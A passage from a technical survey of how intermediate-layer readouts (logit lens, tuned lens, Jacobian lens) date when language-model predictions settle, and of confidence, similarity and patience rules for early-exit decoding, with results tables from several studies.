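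Here t is the position of the state, and t′ is that position or any later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of the models it examines, but that the J-lens gives interpretable readings at earlier layers than the logit lens does.

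In the Sagrada Familia example, averaging makes the J-lens less likely to show "Madrid" before the model has computed it. The "Spain" direction may strongly affect "Madrid" when the prompt asks for a capital, but most texts that mention Spain don't ask for one. On average, the direction probably has a much larger effect on the word "Spain" than on "Madrid", so the J-lens should show "Spain" as the intermediate step.

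The J-lens can't simply replace other lenses for dating next-token predictions, though, because it also includes effects on later tokens. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and switched to the next piece of the word only in the final layers. By top-1 agreement, this prediction settles very late, even though the model only has to copy a word from the prompt. The J-lens was picking up other content in the state, so the late date is weak evidence of when the model had computed the next token.

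### Readable information with little influence

*Silent Dissent* compares the J-lens and the logit lens on two-step questions like the one about the Sagrada Familia, where nobody in the conversation names the intermediate entity (Spain). The model first answers correctly, then three scripted participants give the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. In cases where the model gives in, the study looks for the original entity in the hidden state just before the second answer.

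The two lens columns below show how much more often the entity ranked in the top 100 tokens than an unrelated entity did, averaged over selected layers. A value of 0.85 means a difference of 85 percentage points. The last column shows how often the original answer became the top token after the researchers added the entity's J-lens direction to the state at the most effective strength.

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens | Original answer restored |
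|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | at most 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0% |

In both Qwen models, the entity appeared in the J-lens many layers before it appeared in the logit lens. In Gemma, it appeared in both lenses only near the output. These results support the claim that the logit lens can be late, but how strongly depends on the model and the criterion. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had chosen layers where the J-lens did better on separate development questions. When they compared ranks without the top-100 cut-off, the J-lens kept its advantage only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, and the logit lens was slightly ahead in Gemma.

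The last column shows that readability and influence can differ. The entity was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B, but adding its direction had no effect in Gemma. Adding the direction of the original answer worked in all four models, so the method works in general. Even for Qwen3.6-27B the evidence is modest, since adding an unrelated entity's direction restored the answer 9% of the time. Gemma may also use the information in a way that adding one direction at one position doesn't affect.

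J-lens directions influence the output in some other tasks. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model to think of an item in a category and name it, they replaced the J-lens direction for the item it chose with the direction for another item. The new item reached the top five output tokens in 88% of trials.

### Influence without readability

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) covers the reverse case, in which a state changes the answer although no lens can find the answer in it. Nadaf used function vectors, which represent a task such as "give the capital". Each vector is the average hidden state from prompts with worked examples minus the average from prompts without them. Adding it to the state at one layer can make the model perform the task without examples.

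Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding a vector produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time, but the answer appeared in the logit lens's top ten in no more than 10% of examples at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the capital appeared in the logit lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of examples at any layer.

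These two figures come from different runs, because Nadaf applied the lens to states *without* the vector. The lens can find little in a model that rarely starts its reply with the capital unaided. He also read states after adding the vector, but the top-ten rate for capitals in this model rose only to 7.8%.

The scoring probably explains much of the gap. Nadaf counted a reply as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but checked the lens only on the very next token. The answer can't have stayed hidden all the way to the output, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the output.

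A more powerful readout, a small neural network trained on the hidden states, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations after a control for memorisation. Nadaf's version of the tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps (he counts 14 in that test and 10 elsewhere). But his translator could only rescale and shift each coordinate, whereas Belrose and colleagues' translator can also mix coordinates, so a full tuned lens might still find the answer.

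Function vectors often worked best when Nadaf added them in early layers, but the logit lens could be used to read answers only in late ones. Decoding a function vector directly gave incoherent tokens, even for tasks where adding the vector worked more than 90% of the time. The vector seems to carry an instruction that later layers still have to execute. So even if an intervention at an early layer changes the answer, the model may not have decided on an answer by that layer.

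### What causal tests can show about a settling layer

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeatedly for the next most important direction at right angles to those already found. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed each direction from the hidden state, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the model's final output.

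At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from a different text, then checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted in the same way. The match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and it was better in later layers for both. The evidence is therefore weakest for readings from early layers, where the two lenses disagree most about when the model decided.

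Belrose and colleagues ran these tests to validate the lens, and the results make it unlikely that the lens relies on features that the model ignores. But the tests can't show that the model has already decided, because a lens that reaches an answer before the model does could also pass them. In the Sagrada Familia example, removing "Spain" at layer 10 would change both the lens's answer and the model's, even though the model doesn't combine "Spain" with "capital" until layer 20.

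Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. To check a settling layer, a researcher could run two prompts, one answered "Madrid" and the other "Paris", and copy the state at that layer from the Madrid run into the Paris run. If the output changes to "Madrid", the copied state is enough to determine the answer in that context. The decision could still come later, since a state that contains only "Spain" and "capital" might also produce "Madrid" after ten more layers. If the output stays "Paris", the later layers may have recovered the old answer from earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged.

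Balcells and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they edited the part of the model's activations that represents which hidden state the letter-generating process is probably in. Probes could decode this information well from the early-to-middle layers onwards, but edits changed the output most effectively in the final third of the network. When the edits were made in roughly the first third, later layers tended to restore the original prediction. A probe would therefore date the decision to an earlier layer than an intervention would.

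These edits were meant to test whether the represented information affects predictions, and Nadaf used patching to locate where a task transfers between prompt formats. Lioubashevski and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment comes closer to checking settling layers, but it copied states only between positions that already had the same final prediction.

Skipping layers tests whether the later layers are needed. Skipping all of them is the same as applying the logit lens, so it can't serve as an independent check on that lens. If the only question is where the model could stop, neither objection affects the dates. The logit-lens date is still right for early exit, and the tuned-lens date is right for a model that can apply a translator before stopping.

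To separate decision from formatting in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, a researcher would have to remove only the layers from the tuned-lens date up to the start of the late part, then run the late part as usual. If the top token stays the same, the removed layers weren't needed for the choice, and the later logit-lens date probably reflects formatting.

A changed token would be harder to interpret, because the late layers would receive input unlike any in training. The number of layers to keep also matters. An extended logit lens for GPT-Neo keeps only the last layer, and Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful. Keeping more layers makes their input more like what they received in training, but those layers can then compute more of the answer themselves.

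## Can settling be detected before the last layer has run?

Researchers can identify a settling layer only after the last layer has run, because every criterion compares a layer's prediction with the final output. A model that stops early never computes that output, so it has to predict from the layers already run whether the remaining ones would change the token.

Most early-exit rules compute a score c_ℓ after each layer and stop as soon as it reaches a threshold λ:

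exit layer = min { ℓ : c_ℓ ≥ λ }

If no layer reaches the threshold, the model runs all its layers. With greedy decoding, the earliest safe exit is the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, even if another token would have ranked first for a few layers afterwards.

### Four stopping signals

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compares three scores: confidence, similarity and the output of a trained classifier. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule that counts layers.

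- Confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities at a layer, c_ℓ = q_ℓ(v₁) − q_ℓ(v₂). Many studies use the top probability q_ℓ(v₁) alone.
- Similarity is the cosine between successive hidden states, c_ℓ = cos(h_ℓ, h_{ℓ−1}). It needs no readout.
- Patience is a counter n_ℓ that goes up by 1 if the top prediction is the same as at the previous layer and otherwise returns to 0. The model exits when the counter reaches a chosen number t.
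- The trained classifier estimates from h_ℓ alone how likely the layer's top token is to equal the final one. Schuster and colleagues train it on text for which they have run every layer, so the hindsight comparison supplies the labels.

All four can stop too soon. Suppose a 12-layer model continues "The capital of Australia is", and the readout gives these values from layer 5 onwards:

| After layer | Top token | Probability | Gap | Cosine | Patience counter |
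|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sydney | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 6 | Sydney | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7 | Sydney | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 8 | Sydney | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 9 | Canberra | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | Canberra | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 11 | Canberra | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 12 | Canberra | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 3 |

The prediction settles at layer 9, but some criteria stop the model earlier. A threshold of 0.9 on the top probability and a cosine threshold of 0.98 both stop it at layer 7, and a patience of 3 stops it at layer 8. In each case, the model wrongly outputs "Sydney". A gap threshold of 0.9 or a patience of 4 would avoid the mistake, but the model would then run all 12 layers.

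High confidence doesn't show that a prediction has settled, because the readout can assign high probability to a prediction that later layers change. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) measures how often a rule exits on a wrong early prediction and how often it continues past a correct one. Existing rules based on logits had a much higher rate of the first error. That rate depends partly on the threshold, since a stricter threshold reduces premature exits but increases delayed ones.

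Confidence can also mislead if the readout considers only a few labels, as in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025). In the earlier multiple-choice example, "B" had a probability of 0.0004 and the other three letters had 0.0001 each, so "B" gets 57% if the readout considers only those four letters.

Cosine similarity between successive hidden states can miss a small update that changes the prediction. An update a tenth as long as the state, and at right angles to it, leaves the cosine at 0.995, but it can still change the top token if it points towards "Canberra". A few very large entries in the hidden state, like those in Pythia 12B, push the similarity even higher.

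Patience protects against one overconfident layer, but it fails when several layers in a row share the same error. A readout that returns "the" after each of the first six layers will exit at layer 4 with a patience of 3, whatever the input. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two classes, patience improves accuracy if

n − t < (1/(2q))^t · (p/q) − p

where n is the number of internal classifiers, q their error rate and p the error rate of the final one. With n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of 4 is enough. However, the power of t suggests that the proof treats errors at different layers as independent. In a transformer each layer only adds to a running sum, so neighbouring layers will often make the same mistake.

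The trained classifier learns which states *usually* precede agreement. A country's best-known city is often its capital, so stopping at a state like the one at layer 7 may have been safe in most of the training text.

### Results on older models

Schuster and colleagues tested their scores on T5, a model with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. The writing part had eight layers. The table shows the average number of layers per token when they allowed the output to differ from the full model's by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

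| Signal | News summaries | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Similarity | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Hindsight | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The hindsight row shows the result of exiting at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. Confidence came closest to this result but still used nearly four times as many layers on summaries. It also requires scoring every vocabulary token at every layer, which more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic on summaries. Generation was still 1.4 times faster because the scoring can run in parallel with the next layer.

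The very low hindsight figures don't apply to ordinary language models. Schuster and colleagues had trained T5 to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on later layers. Hu found that in recent models without such training, most predictions settle late.

Zhou and colleagues tested patience on language-understanding tasks with ALBERT, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With a patience of 6, the model ran 1.57 times as fast and its average score rose from 84.4 to 85.1. With BERT, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.5% to 83.6% on one of the main tasks. These scores measure correct answers, so they can rise when an early exit gives a different answer from the last layer. ALBERT's error rate on one dataset rose after layer 10, so stopping earlier avoids some errors.

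On the 48-layer GPT-2, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared the similarity and confidence rules with their own classifier, which predicts whether the top token has already settled. At its most accurate setting, the classifier got 40.0% of next words right and would have made the model about 1.19 times as fast. The confidence rule reached 35.9% with a speedup of 1.13, and the similarity rule reached 37.5% with a speedup of 1.003. The similarity rule hardly ever skipped a layer, so its accuracy should be close to the full model's. That would make the classifier more accurate than the full model, which is possible but odd enough to need a check against the full model on the same tokens.

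### Calibrating the threshold

Schuster and colleagues choose a threshold that limits how much the early-exit text can differ from the full model's text. Let D be any measure of difference between 0 and 1. The aim is

P( E[D(early text, full text)] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here δ is the average difference the user will tolerate, and ε is the accepted risk that calibration picks a bad threshold. The procedure has four steps:

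1. Start with a threshold λ close to 1, at which the model rarely exits early.
2. Run the model with and without early exit on n sample prompts and compute the average difference, D̄(λ).
3. Accept λ if D̄(λ) is below δ and exp(−2n(δ − D̄(λ))²) is at most ε.
4. Lower λ by a small step and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last accepted value.

If the first threshold fails, the model runs all its layers. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, the average difference in the sample must be at most 0.061 for a threshold to pass. With fewer than 150 prompts, no threshold passes under this formula, even if the two texts are always identical. In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter version of the test. The procedure needs no human labels, because the full model's output is the reference.

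The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so individual texts can still differ a lot. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, and the threshold needed can vary widely between sources. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) attached a trained readout, similar to a tuned lens, at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the tokens that exited early were acceptable. That threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.89 for English explanations and 0.98 for the same explanations in Chinese. A threshold calibrated on arithmetic would be far too low for Chinese, and the Chinese threshold would cut early exits on arithmetic from 96% of tokens to 50%.

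Kaplan's definition of "acceptable" is looser than top-1 agreement. An early token counts if it belongs to the smallest set of most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the final probability. In the newspaper example from OLMo3-7B, exiting early with "Times" would be acceptable even though the full model's top token is "Guardian".

### Why one matching token doesn't secure the rest

Small error rates add up over a text. If each token has a 0.99 probability of matching the full model's choice, independently of the others, all 200 tokens of an answer match only 13% of the time. After the first mismatch, the model continues from a different text.

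Exiting early can change later tokens even when the predicted token matches the full model's. Later tokens attend to the states of earlier ones at every layer, and a token that exits at layer 8 of 32 has no states above that layer. Schuster and colleagues supply the missing states by copying the exit state upwards. To isolate the effect of copying, they let T5 exit only where the top token already matched the full model's. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model, so copying barely lowered the score.

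It did much more harm in a later test. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports what seems to be the same experiment on LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, and ROUGE-L fell from 37.62 to 29.63 on summaries of several news articles. Scores fell by at most 1.2 points in the two ordinary T5 models tested, whose exit states were more similar to their final states.

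An early mismatch affects more of the text than a late one. Schuster and colleagues therefore also use a threshold that starts high and falls with the token's position k in the output:

λ_k = 0.9 λ + 0.1 · exp(−τk/N)

N is the maximum output length and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. The falling threshold helps limit the damage from mismatches, but a mismatch isn't always harmful. In the paper's example, swapping the adjectives in "the concert was wonderful and long" changes two tokens but barely affects the meaning.

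In some tasks, a single token decides whether the answer is right. Kaplan gave 60 arithmetic problems to three models, all of which solved every problem when run in full. With exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 10, Qwen2.5-7B solved 12 and Llama-3.1-8B solved 28. Yet 87% of Qwen2.5-7B's early tokens on arithmetic were acceptable by the token-level measure, the highest share among the seven kinds of text he tested. An answer has around 200 tokens, of which perhaps five determine the result. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased the number solved to 34 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 11 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

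### Stopping signals and hindsight on recent models

Gu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, measuring how much of the model's depth remained after the top token had settled and how much of it a confidence rule could skip. They set the rule's threshold on half of their 64 test sequences so that 95% of exits agreed with the full model, then applied it to the other half.

| Readout | SmolLM3-3B, settled | SmolLM3-3B, skipped | OLMo3-7B, settled | OLMo3-7B, skipped |
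|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Jacobian lens | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 82% | 45% | 81% | 42% |

With Gu and colleagues' own readout, a rule based on confidence could skip a little over half of the layers that could be skipped in hindsight. With the logit lens on OLMo3-7B, it could skip about a third. This comparison slightly favours confidence, because the rule is allowed to be wrong on 5% of tokens. But their readout runs each state through the later layers, so it saves no computation. The two lenses would save some, but few layers could be skipped, and the lenses' probabilities were poor indicators of whether their predictions were correct. On SmolLM3-3B, the logit lens's confidence differed from its accuracy by 63 percentage points on average. Gu and colleagues left out the tuned lens, which might have done better.

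Kaplan's trained readout partly fills that gap. At layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, he tested how well each signal identified acceptable tokens. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, depending on the kind of text, while a linear classifier on the hidden state had one of 0.59 to 0.75. The cosine between neighbouring layers was no better than chance. Measuring confidence by the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities or the entropy made little difference. The ranking matches Schuster and colleagues' results on summaries and translation, but Lioubashevski and colleagues found that their classifier beat confidence. The two classifiers had different targets, models and layers, so these results don't show which signal is better in general.

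Hindsight figures also leave out the arithmetic needed to compute confidence. Computing it once takes as much arithmetic as 9.2 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.4 layers in Qwen2.5-7B, so in a small model the checks can use up much of the computation saved by skipping later layers.

In the test by Wei and colleagues, which used the final logits, the other models skipped even fewer layers than gpt-oss-20B. On the multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-2-7B skipped 4.7% of its layers, Llama-3-8B 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. They call these figures upper bounds, but a rule based on all the logits can keep the model running after the top token is already right. In Hu's runs of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, about a quarter of the parameters lay above the average settling layer. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding (D³)* (2025) gives an even more optimistic figure, with about 95% of tokens correct by 70%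 of the depth. Its formula requires a match at only one layer, so it may count first crossings.

A convergence criterion can be so strict that a learned exit rule has no early-settling tokens to learn from. *TIDE* (2026) uses routers, small components that decide at certain layers whether a token can exit. At a convergence threshold of 0.98, all 314,530 calibration tokens in Qwen3-8B converged only at layer 35 of 36. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all calibration tokens likewise converged only at layer 31 of 32, yet the router let 5% of tokens exit at layer 11. If the calibration text was representative, those tokens exited before converging by the paper's own standard.

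*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested how well confidence at an exit predicts whether the decision will change in later layers, using a 28-layer encoder that makes each decision in one pass. The top probability at layer 20 separated decisions that later changed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.64 on data like the encoder's training data and 0.78 on public datasets. The full model's margin reached 0.90 and 0.81, but computing it requires running the last layer.

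## Which conclusions survive a change of criterion?

Most studies of settling layers use one readout and one criterion. A finding is more credible if it also holds under a second readout or criterion that doesn't share the first one's weakness. In the few studies that check this, the finding sometimes changes.

### Common words in the early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* makes one of the broadest claims about prediction trajectories. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues propose that language models first guess common words and then refine these guesses as they take in more context. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, all released before 2025.

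Researchers cut Wikipedia passages at random points, decoded the state after every layer, and sorted the top predictions by how often those tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens account for about 24% of the text. In Pythia, they made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about 34% of the final predictions.

Most of the early guesses later changed. When Pythia's first-layer guess was one of the ten most common tokens, the final prediction was different almost 80% of the time. When the guess was outside the thousand most common, it was different nearly every time. (For early guesses in general, the paper gives both "more than 80%" and "60–80%".)

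Gupta and colleagues also tried the logit lens, and the first finding reversed, with most early top guesses falling outside the thousand most common tokens. They attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers. This is plausible because about 98% of Pythia's vocabulary is outside the top thousand, so a lens that decoded noise would return mostly rare tokens. But if they are right, the claim about common words depends entirely on the tuned lens. The reversal also suggests that the tokens the logit lens tends to return in GPT-Neo need not be common words.

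### Does the guess come from the model or the lens?

The tuned lens could produce common words even if the model hasn't guessed anything. Suppose the state at some layer contains no information about the next token. The translator can then do no better than give one distribution q at every position, and its training loss is

mean KL(p ‖ q) = constant − Σ_v p̄(v) · log q(v)

where p̄(v) is the average final probability of token v. The loss is lowest when q equals p̄. Such a lens would always return the same common token, and a lens with only a little information would still lean towards common ones.

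A constant offset can store token frequencies. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes a German-to-English translation model whose final offset started at the logarithm of each token's frequency. Removing that offset seemed to reverse the usual relationship between a token's frequency and the probability the model gave it. The translator's offset b_ℓ could have a similar role.

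The first-layer states must still contain some information about the next token, even if it comes only from the current one. A lens that used only token frequencies would always make the same guess, but up to a quarter of Pythia's first-layer guesses were outside the ten most common tokens. The guesses within the top ten also matched the final prediction about 20% of the time, while an uninformed guess would match about 7% of the time at best. That 7% is the estimated share of "the" in Pythia's final predictions. "The" makes up 4–5% of Wikipedia, and its share of the predictions is perhaps 7% if all ten common tokens are overrepresented there to the same degree.

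The harder question is whether the lens adds the preference for common words. Gupta and colleagues give three reasons to think that it doesn't:

- They argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer, since every translator has the same training objective. But a translator falls back on frequencies only when the state tells it little, and that happens mainly in early layers. The worry predicts the pattern they found.
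- They compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the final layer's average, and the two matched. A lens that knew only frequencies would match perfectly, because its q equals p̄, so this comparison can't rule one out.
- They retrained the translators with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in Pythia's early layers.

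The third test is the most informative, but its strength depends on how they reduced the contribution of "the". If they scaled down the term for "the" inside every KL sum, an uninformed translator would have given "the" about a thousandth of its usual probability relative to other tokens and would never have ranked it first. The persistence of "the" as the top prediction would then count against the worry. If they instead gave less weight to positions where "the" is the final prediction, the translator could still learn to favour it from all the positions where it is a close runner-up.

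The test also left the other common tokens at full weight. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in the unembedding matrices of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encodes how frequent each token is. They recovered it by fitting the logarithm of token frequency to the rows of the matrix, without running the model. A translator that moves states along this direction to predict "of" or "and" will also raise the score of "the", unless it learns a separate correction.

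Liu and colleagues also provide evidence that models do fall back on frequencies. They measured how far the final state points along this direction:

λ = (d · y) / β

Here y is the final state after normalisation, d is the direction as a unit vector, and β is the length to which d must be scaled to reproduce the token frequencies. A λ of 1 means the frequencies count at full strength, and 0 means they don't count. In Llama models, λ started high in Wikipedia passages and fell as the context grew. It jumped back up when a second article began mid-passage, and it stayed high when the tokens were in random order.

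These measurements need no trained lens, but they cover only the final state. The logit lens gives a hint about the early layers, where it mostly shows rare words. If early states pointed strongly along the frequency direction, it would show common ones. So the preference for common words probably enters the state in later layers, and the tuned lens supplies it in advance. That would fit Belrose and colleagues' explanation that the translator compensates for the average update of the remaining layers.

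The early guess would then be the best prediction someone could make from the early state and how the model usually behaves, rather than a guess the model has already made. To check this, researchers could train a translator with only an offset, which ignores the state, and report how much the full translator improves on it at each layer.

### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the final prediction ranked first, and averaged it by word type. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this was around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Using the last layer at which the prediction moved into first place gave the same order.

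However, a lens that predicts "the" by default will make determiners seem to settle early under either rule. A better check is to use a readout with a different default prediction, such as the logit lens.

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. It tracked the rank of the actual next word in the text and counted the word as settled at the first layer where its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers in a row. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9, determiners at about 25, verbs at about 27 and proper nouns at 27.9.

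The order agrees with Gupta and colleagues, but the criterion makes it weak evidence. In a 28-layer model, a run of five stable layers must begin by layer 24, and Rathi assigns layer 28 to every word without such a run. A mean of 27.9 therefore implies that at most about 4% of proper nouns settled.

The differences could also come from accuracy. A word can keep exactly the same rank much more easily at first place than at, say, 3,000th. The actual determiner ranked first at some layer in 67% of cases, compared with 19% for verbs. If all the words that ranked first at some layer settled at layer 23.5 and the rest got the default of 28, the means would be 25.0 for determiners and 27.2 for verbs, almost exactly what Rathi reports. His results are thus compatible with no difference in timing between the determiners and verbs that the model gets right.

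Function words still probably settle earlier than content words, since they are often easy to predict from the words around them. But the 15-layer gap in Pythia and Llama3 may be an overestimate. Comparing function and content words with similar frequencies and final margins would give a better estimate.

The order in which candidates for a single position settle has been tested less. Lioubashevski and colleagues found this order using only the logit lens, and a weaker version appeared in a model with random weights.

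### Facts and fixed options

Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer takes the most layers to predict. When Pythia correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the three tokens first became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The pattern was similar when they used the last crossing instead of the first. In an early-exit test on Pythia, early layers also matched the final prediction much more often for the last token of an answer, but this test used the same lens.

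They also found that single-token answers appeared earlier than the first token of longer ones, at around layer 15 compared with layer 25 in Pythia. This held only for correct answers. Among wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 judged to be attempts at a fact, longer answers did not need more layers to begin. The third token still appeared at an earlier layer than the first in all four models. So the order within an answer seems fairly solid, but the comparison between short and long answers depends on which answers the analysis includes.

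Their best-supported claim is that, on questions with a fixed set of options, the model first moves the valid options to the top of its ranking and only then chooses between them. To test this without a lens, they copied the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

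The tuned-lens criterion places this transition at the first layer where the top four tokens are exactly the four letters or, for sentiment questions, the top two are the two labels. That layer matched the patching result in three models but was too late in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top tokens on sentiment questions and lowercase letters sometimes appeared among them on multiple-choice ones. A criterion that allowed one extra token would have given an earlier layer. Patching therefore supports the two phases without relying on a lens, but the layer assigned to the transition still depends on the ranking criterion.

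### Gradual convergence

The claim that predictions approach the final one with depth has been tested most widely. *From Words to Amino Acids* examines it in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The models studied include ones trained to predict the next amino acid, fill in masked ones, or restore corrupted sequences. An earlier version used the logit lens, while a revision uses the tuned lens for sequence input and keeps the logit lens for protein structure.

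With both lenses, the KL divergence from the final distribution generally fell with depth and top-1 agreement rose, but the early-layer values depended on the lens. In the ESM2 family, agreement under the logit lens was low in early layers and rose most in the final ones, whereas under the tuned lens it was often already fairly high in early layers. Token frequency may again explain part of this early agreement, because there are only about 20 amino acids and always guessing the most common one would often be right.

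The general trend is also a modest claim, because KL divergence has to reach zero at the last layer. Its pace is more informative. In the GPT-2 Small figures from *Darkness Visible*, accuracy rises slowly up to L5 and quickly from L6 to L9 under both lenses, though the contrast is sharper under the logit lens. These figures are averages, so individual predictions may still change suddenly.

In the first of the protein study's two further checks, Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues removed one layer's update at some positions and measured the effect on later layers at other positions. In most models, removing late layers' updates had little effect. This test doesn't require a lens, but it too has a built-in trend, because the last layer's update at one position can't reach any other position. The result for the multimodal model ESM3 is more informative because it runs against this trend, with the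 weakest effects coming from the earliest layers.

The second check scored mutations from every layer, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements. For ESM2, these scores hardly improved over the first half of the network, while the larger models did well by the middle layers and gained little at the end. The scores came from the model's standard output step (a logit lens), so the lack of early improvement could mean that early layers contain little information about mutations, or that they contain information the output step can't extract.

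### Comparisons between models

A lens may decode one model better than another, so a difference in settling layers doesn't always mean a difference in computation. This matters for *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which adds a memory module to a transformer. The module turns hidden states into short binary codes, looks up a stored vector for each sequence of two or three codes, and adds the result to the hidden state. The lookup is meant to spare the model from using several layers to assemble a familiar phrase.

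They report that the module makes information about the prediction appear earlier. In a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters, the KL divergence between the logit-lens reading and the final output was higher than in the baseline at layer 1, but lower at most later layers. According to the caption, the module isn't yet in place at the shallowest layer, so the difference there must come from how training with the module changed the rest of the model. The later differences could partly have the same cause, since this training may have brought the intermediate states closer to the form that the output step takes as input without producing the answer any sooner.

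Zheng and colleagues don't report a tuned lens or top-1 agreement, but they have two other kinds of evidence. The first is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Several middle layers of the new model most resembled baseline layers two or three steps deeper. CKA doesn't use the output step, so this result doesn't depend on the lens. Interpreting the size of the shift would also require comparing two baseline models trained from different random starts.

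The second is a version with one fewer layer, which averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the 24-layer baseline. It did worse on two of the five, but one of those was MMLU, where both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so that difference means little. The better average doesn't show that predictions settle earlier, though the module may well compensate for a missing layer.

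Some comparisons between models are less sensitive to the lens. In an appendix, *Surrogate Fidelity* repeats its layer-by-layer correlations between models, using a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts. Changing the lens seemed to make little difference, as one would expect for correlations, although the test used only one random seed and a few layers. Kapl and colleagues also used both lenses, but Hu's ranking of six models was not checked with a second lens.

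### Layer numbers and links with accuracy

The specific layer at which a prediction settles is much harder to defend than the order in which predictions settle. In GPT-2 Small, switching to the tuned lens moves the layer at which accuracy reaches 10% by four layers, and the layer at which it reaches 20% by one layer.

A shift of even a few layers can matter in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses lenses to choose where to add a steering vector, which pushes the model towards a particular output. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens identified the best layer or came close for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens succeeded only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens indicated layer 21 instead of 24, and the vector had only 8% of its best effect.

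The tuned lens was still better at reading answers in the middle layers. But a steering vector has to work through the model's own output step, without a translator, so a layer number is useful only for purposes that suit the readout used to find it.

Correlations with settling depth can also depend on the criterion. Chen and colleagues found a correlation between late settling and correct answers, but it changed sign on one benchmark when they replaced JSD with KL divergence. When Belrose and colleagues switched lenses, the correlation between prediction depth and how late the model learned an answer changed sign on two of 11 datasets.

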